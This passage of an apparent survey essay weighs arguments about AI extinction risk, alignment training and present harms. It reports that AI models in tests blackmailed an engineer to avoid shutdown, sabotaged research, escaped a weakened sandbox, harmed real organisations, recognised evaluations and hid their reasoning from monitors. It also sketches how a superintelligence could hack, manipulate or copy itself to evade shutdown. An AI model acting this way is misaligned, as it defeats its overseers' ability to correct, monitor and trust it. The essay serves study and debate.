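The disagreement with halt advocates is sharpest over whether developers can find and fix problems one at a time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first try where failure could kill everyone, but he rejected the idea that they can learn little from experiments and failures before then.

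Amodei is similarly unconvinced that training will naturally produce a system that seeks power. He thinks people who say so have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that real models are psychologically stranger than they assume. But he accepts that some models will probably go wrong in some way, and wants to study how.

How far this approach can go depends on how hard alignment is. Hubinger uses a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that ranks difficulty from trivial to impossible, with building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and a famously hard question in mathematics as the steps in between. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error. If alignment is at the far end of the scale, trial and error could fix many problems and still leave a system that fails when it matters.

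In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides situations into safe ones, where an AI could not successfully go rogue, and dangerous ones, where it could. He argues that developers should first get an AI to follow instructions in safe situations, then make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there. Because nobody can rehearse the dangerous situations, developers must also study how the AI's behaviour carries over to new settings until they can justifiably trust it in dangerous ones. Finally, the instructions themselves have to rule out going rogue.

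Other researchers have moved towards problems they can measure. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now tries to solve specific safety problems and uses experiments to check its progress. Some safeguard builders also work on ways to contain models they don't trust.

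### Whether alignment training works

The most informative study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), investigated why AI models had resorted to blackmail in an earlier experiment and looked for training that would remove the behavior. In that experiment, Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, an engineer planned to shut them down and they had the means to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The new study mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training on text ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they couldn't have learned about the test from it.

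They concluded that chat-based safety training had left a gap when Claude had to act with tools. Claude seemed to treat the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as AIs do in stories. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

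| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those answers | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

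Thousands of examples of good conduct made little difference until the answers also gave good reasons. The advice in the last row worked just as well with far less text, even though it looked much less like the test because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

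Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas very similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

This makes one of Anthropic's headline results less impressive. The company's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on close imitations of the test, and later models could have read about the original. The experiments on older models are better evidence because they show that what a model learned in one kind of situation affected its behavior in another.

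AI may soon do much of this work itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't worked on and to larger models. The agents also outdid 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults already had public tests. A system that hides its aims from its developers would be harder to fix, because nobody has a reliable way to measure that fault.

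The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also look like evidence of a successful fix. Anthropic tested the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so most of the improvement came before this release.

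Anthropic rated the new model's risk of dangerous misaligned behaviour as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. The company had rated catastrophic risk "very low" earlier in the year but had raised this to "low" by August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests.

### What a good test result is worth

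Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was much less optimistic about alignment training in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that only some training carries over. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, when Anthropic already had the better methods, so those methods evidently hadn't solved the general problem.

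Good scores are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's stricter measure counts only audits in which the model's internal activity suggests that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the figure by that measure was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

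Neither number shows that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. It could suspect a test and behave no differently, which is what it should do under its constitution. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. In the four incidents that led to the search of transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. Believing that nothing was real may have made it less careful.

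Simulated surroundings don't explain all of the misbehaviour seen in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had switched off the anti-hacking safeguards used in its public models, so these runs are better evidence of what the model was inclined to do than of what an ordinary user could make it do.

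Developers may also be losing some of their ways of finding new problems. They often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey's team is responding by trying to read the model's internal activity directly.

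Anthropic's safety argument depends on the tests being right. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", but that if there were one, other protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report acknowledges that its analysis is limited because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

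On this evidence, developers can often fix a fault they have found and can measure. They have much less reason to trust a fix in situations they haven't tested, and Carlsmith's plan depends on that trust. Halt advocates could accept every result in *Teaching Claude Why* without changing their minds, since none of those models could have defeated humanity. The results do count against the more pessimistic view that developers can't shape a model's behavior at all beyond its training examples.

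### The promise to pause

Karnofsky's compromise relied on companies stopping when they reached a danger sign. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its protections could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards, and it separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

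Anthropic replied to critics that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors pressed ahead. The company had also hoped that governments would turn voluntary policies like its own into rules for everyone, but that hadn't happened in Washington. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, publicly defended the change.

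The reply has some merit, because a pause by the leader gains only a few months if several competitors are a few months behind. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. The change also weakens the claim that a careful company sets norms, because a company that will stop only if its rivals stop is following them on the most important decision. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft and told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to cope with AI catastrophes. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A public statement of November 2026 that called Anthropic unsafe mentioned the decision.

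Some early supporters think the erosion began sooner. After a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen believed that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model advanced the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment, and without a written promise it's hard to say who is right.

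Competition is visible in Anthropic's behaviour. The company released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and at a lower price. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI already makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. He objects strongly to the company's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating such research. Anthropic had revised that threshold in August. A company that writes its own limits can always revise them, sometimes for good reasons, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

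This means that an argument for working at the frontier can't rest solely on Anthropic's promise to stop. Someone who finds the rest of the argument convincing has good reason to want a law that binds both Anthropic and its competitors. None of this shows that Anthropic's safety research is bad or that its staff are insincere.

### People who warn and build

Hubinger warned colleagues at Anthropic that alignment remains unsolved, then published a version of the warning while continuing to work there. Amodei's essay, which is as long as a short book, warns of AI that escapes control and of terrorists and dictators who use it. Sceptics can reasonably suspect a company's warnings when they make its product sound powerful. That suspicion fits Anthropic's reports on its own models' break-ins less well, because those reports gave its critics useful material.

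Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has no such product to sell. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and he chairs an international scientific report on AI safety. He thinks the danger comes largely from agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. This system would explain observations and estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and it could block an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm was too high.

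Bengio therefore builds safeguards without accepting that he has to help win the AI race, and he supports a ban on the kind of AI he fears while working on an alternative. He says an AI that guards against an agent must be at least as intelligent as the agent, so his alternative has to keep up with the agents companies are building. Those companies have far more money and computing power than LawZero.

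## The case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Halt advocates and safeguard builders disagree about how to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. Present-harms critics start with people AI has already hurt, and many of them think the argument about extinction makes those people harder to help.

### Who gets hurt and who is responsible

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They point to wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. AI companies take the work of artists and writers without paying for it, and contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling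 data. Employers lay people off, then hire them back on lower pay to correct the software's output. Gebru makes a similar criticism in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), arguing that AI entrenches bias because it learns from an internet where even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

In all these cases somebody chose to build or use the system, and the critics want to hold that person or company responsible. The same point was their main objection to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Gebru's dispute with Google. Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, replied within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, argued that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations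 deploying automated systems" and called on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds had overshadowed these. Black applicants can sue a landlord or a software company if a tenant-screening program discriminates against them, but when the danger is a machine with a will of its own, the company that built it can present itself as one more potential victim.

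The critics also object to who sets the agenda. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bristow and colleagues describe a wider suspicion that the people who worry about extinction are mostly affluent, highly educated white men, who are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everybody does. The research group Data & Society said in *AI Harms Are Already Here* that it didn't need the industry to supply the values for these systems, and that it wanted the government to protect people's rights now.

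The critics were still making this case in late 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, meaning an industry's control of the rules that should restrain it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war.

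Later evidence has weakened one part of the 2023 case. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason, but AI agents have since outdone experienced researchers at inventing some kinds of safety training. The rest of the case doesn't depend on AI being incapable. If the police arrest an innocent person because of a faulty match, the harm is the same however capable the company's other products are.

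### The distraction argument in premises

Critics who call extinction a distraction may be making any of three claims. The first is that attention is limited and talk of extinction draws it away from present harms. The second is that money and laws go to the problems that get attention. The third is that talk of extinction serves the interests of AI companies. These claims need different evidence, and some could be true without the others. For example, a company could profit from frightening people even if the public still worried about bias as much as before.

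Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, combine all three in their reconstruction of the argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
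   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues examine the four effects one at a time and find little evidence that talk of extinction causes any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. They also argue that politicians have kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, while California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

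They reject the second premise too, because attention isn't a fixed quantity. A person who starts to worry about extinction may become more interested in everything else that could go wrong with AI. But they concede that there could be some distraction and that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk are real.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked much of the criticism. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but parts of it aren't critical enough of his side. Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. This shows that executives would have influence anyway, but fear of extinction could still add to that influence, and Gebru complains that it gives them a better excuse for writing their own rules. The examples from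 Washington and California, all from 2023 and 2024, show that politicians hadn't abandoned present harms, but not whether they would have done more about them if nobody had been talking about extinction.

### Do warnings about extinction reduce concern about other harms?

The claim about attention is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

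Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines.

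| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect on rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
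| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they tested many hypotheses.

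The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. The only result in the critics' favour came in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

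This is good evidence against the simple claim that a frightening story about extinction makes people forget about bias and job losses, but weaker evidence about attention in general. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, but a journalist with one article to write or a minister with one free hour has to choose between them. The first two experiments did ask people to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

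In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes made the cautious claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. People who worry about extinction have been less cautious. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Two other findings support a similar conclusion. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when the message is about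 jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction holds the public's attention less well than present harms do, and campaigners who want regulation for any reason might do better to talk about those harms.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Häggström and Swoboda et al. both rely on an informal study from December 2023 for evidence from outside survey experiments. It looked at what happened to AI ethics after that spring's open letters made extinction a major news story. Google searches for most of the leading ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million over two years to DAIR. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

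The study also found some evidence for the critics. In a statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in AI and copyright. Three of the four round tables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as a climate summit spends more time on warming than on air pollution.

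When the warnings appeared, ChatGPT had been out for only a few months and was drawing people to every question about AI. Interest in ethics could therefore have grown even if the warnings were limiting it. Its share of total interest in AI could also have shrunk while the total grew, which the critics would reasonably count as distraction. The study covered less than a year, and its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction. Häggström calls the evidence preliminary and concludes only that critics have been too certain that attention to safety hurts ethics.

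Neither kind of study can settle the claim about money and law. Hoes and Gilardi's article reports people's beliefs, not spending or legislation. The list of grants does cover spending, but foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

Public opinion may be the wrong place to look for this distraction. Bristow and colleagues report that many in AI ethics see the other side as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. If that is how extinction gets onto the agenda, a handful of donors and advisers could redirect funding and legislation without changing what the public worries about. A proper test would follow funders and legislators who took up the issue over several years and compare their actions with those of similar funders and legislators who never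 did.

### Do the companies benefit?

The claim about company interests doesn't depend on any of these results. When executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, DAIR's Dylan Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Baker contrasted the statement with exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes.

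Bristow and colleagues explain how such a warning could benefit AI companies. It makes their products seem immensely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A company can also appear responsible by asking for regulation of future superintelligence while avoiding regulation of the products it sells now. None of this requires anyone to lie, and Bristow and colleagues think well-meaning academics can help the companies by accident.

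Swoboda and colleagues consider this a risky strategy for a company, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation now. They also see little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues have a point about the risk, because a company can't control what people demand once it has told them its product might kill them. But a company might still find the strategy attractive, especially if it expects to help write the rules.

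The danger may be real even if AI companies benefit from warnings about it, just as a flood warning may be correct even though it helps a firm sell flood barriers. Some people who warn of extinction also want to shut the companies down.

### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that harms which look separate from existential risk could add up to an existential catastrophe. The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that such a catastrophe would be a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until an event those systems would once have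 withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then AI propaganda and deepfakes have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on what is true. Criminals have hijacked huge numbers of insecure household devices. Constant surveillance has worn away trust in governments, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Countries still function, and none of these problems threatens humanity on its own.

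Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down the weakened financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. People who no longer trust official information are harder to calm or organise. AI systems that run hospitals and communications begin to fail in conditions they can't handle. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier world the same attack would still have been a disaster, but engineers would have restored the power and people would have cooperated in the meantime.

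The story explains how present harms could matter to someone who cares only about existential risk, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is. The attack is already a catastrophe, so the years of accumulated damage only have to explain why nobody recovers, which is the hardest part to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how quickly a crisis can spread, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, which makes it an awkward example. Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis needs computer simulations and better ways to tell when society is approaching a dangerous threshold.

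The distinction also affects what governments should do. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, with international monitoring like the system that limits nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread from bank to bank. A government could do both, but a treaty that successfully banned superintelligence would not prevent most of the harms in the 2040 story.

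### Proposals to join ethics and safety

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, wants the two fields to become allies. He thinks their natural opponents are accelerationists, who play down both kinds of risk. He borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users tricked it into producing racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. Companies can't reliably control what they build, and this is a problem both for people who want AI to be less racist and for people who fear that AI will kill them.

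He also finds the hostility one-sided. Safety researchers seldom object to ethics research itself, he says, while many ethicists want talk of extinction to stop. But it is easier to tolerate research on present harms if you think those harms are less serious. In 2023 Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and her supporters were unlikely to see that as an offer to work together.

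Some critics don't want an alliance. Bender, in a 2023 post that OODA Loop republished in part, called it "ahistorical" to describe the disagreement as a schism. The two fields do have separate origins. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace safety research and accelerationism to the same group of movements, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several others. Torres expects safety researchers to rejoin the race as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström admits that the heads of the leading companies, who warn about extinction and race ahead anyway, fit this description. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. They cite his remark that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias, but leave out the end of the sentence, which says that bias needs urgent action.

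Bristow and colleagues think that sorting everyone into two camps is part of the problem. Ethicists and safety researchers both worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable companies, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues suggest joint campaigns on specific issues, experiments to settle factual disputes, and more people willing to say publicly when the other side is right. They also report that some ethicists would cooperate if safety researchers first acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could make that concession without giving up any of their beliefs.

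A merged agenda could still hide conflicts between the two concerns. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but seem useless to someone worried about a superintelligence with its own goals. Engineers who work on one problem have less time for the other. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving each concern its own team within a government or other institution. This would protect the smaller concern from neglect, but someone would still have to divide the budget between the teams.

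The two groups also have different reasons for caring about harm. Bristow and colleagues associate safety research with utilitarian values, which favour helping the greatest number of people, including future generations. They associate ethics research with egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give more weight to people who are already worst off. Kasirzadeh's framework doesn't remove this difference. It gives a reason to prevent harms that weaken society, but a wrongful arrest probably doesn't make civilisation more likely to collapse. If officials ranked harms by their contribution to existential risk, they would put that arrest near the bottom, and the critics' original complaint was that people like the prisoner come last.

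## The case that the arguments for extinction are weak

Present-harms critics can leave open whether AI might one day kill everyone, because harms such as wrongful arrests matter either way. Extinction sceptics address that question directly, though few say extinction is impossible. Some argue that too many obstacles stand in the way, others that intelligence brings less power than halt advocates suppose, and others that nobody can test the theory behind the warnings.

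### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

The fullest version of the argument from obstacles is a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then ask what would have to happen before it could wipe out humanity.

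They first dispute the popular idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones, using plants as a counterexample. The rapid spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They say that one species destroys another by competing for the same resources, hunting it or ruining its environment, and that AI currently does none of these.

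AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to protect people until machines could run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories by themselves, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software. To kill people on a large scale, AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments would have to build autonomous ones first. It could wreck the climate by multiplying data centres only if people built them. Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints, at which people would see the danger growing and could intervene.

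They also use the checkpoints to answer the claim that even a tiny chance of extinction should outweigh everything else. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite, so the same reasoning could justify bombing data centres. They point out that societies don't treat asteroid strikes this way, although a large one could end humanity. They would still fund some research on rogue AI, but they oppose making extinction a global priority, partly because they think it distracts from present harms.

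The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability really is tiny. Someone who puts it at 5% doesn't need infinite costs to justify drastic action. So the checkpoints have to carry most of the argument, and Swoboda and colleagues, who use "existential risk" to mean extinction, set it out in premises:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
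2. These include people's decision to build it, their control of the resources it needs, the development of a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Halt advocates could accept that conclusion, since having an opportunity to prevent a disaster doesn't mean that anyone will take it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one", which could also sum up MIRI's position. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause was itself an attempt to use a checkpoint, as Swoboda and colleagues remark, but none of the leading AI companies paused.

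People who find the extinction arguments convincing think checkpoints would be of little use once a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks through software flaws nobody else had found, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone could turn it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried more about malicious users than about a superintelligence.

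Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. But developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and new models have shown abilities nobody predicted. Rival companies would also have to agree to stop, even though each would have a financial reason to play down the danger.

Even if the argument from dependence succeeds, it applies only to extinction. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but it might also have a reason to keep them permanently under control.

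### Five barriers or one

The checkpoint argument is persuasive partly because small probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied. Suppose an AI has to get past five barriers and has a 30% chance at each. If the barriers are independent, so that passing one makes it no more likely to pass another, its chance of passing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if a single common cause determines whether it passes all five or none, the chance is 30%.

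These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the barriers are independent. The middle row below assumes a 10% chance that a common cause lets the AI past every barrier. Otherwise the barriers are independent, and the AI has about a 22% chance of getting past each one, which keeps its overall chance of getting past any single barrier at 30%.

| How the barriers are related | Chance of passing all five |
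|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.24% |
| 10% chance of a common cause, otherwise independent | About 10% |
| Always open or shut together | 30% |

A modest chance of a common cause therefore makes the total about forty times larger. Hacking could be one such cause, because the same skill might give an AI money, computing power and access to laboratories. Persuasion could be another. Richards and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates people into building its power stations or deploying weapons for it, and they recommend teaching people to spot manipulation, as companies already teach staff to spot phishing emails. That training may help at each barrier, but it doesn't make the barriers independent. Competition between companies or countries could also be a common cause, if it led people to relax every safeguard at once.

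The sceptics can point out that some barriers are different in kind. Talking a bank manager into a loan doesn't produce robots that can mine copper, and a chip factory takes years to build however persuasive its owner is. Barriers can also be related in a way that protects people. If an AI is caught at one, people will probably strengthen the others, which could reduce its chance of passing all five to below 0.24%. A long list of obstacles is reassuring only if there is reason to think that no single ability or human failing would get an AI past most of them.

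### AI as normal technology

The checkpoint essay relied heavily on what machines couldn't yet do. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made a case that was meant to hold even if AI became much more capable. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

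They expect it to take decades because a new method has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better AI speeds up only part of this process. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

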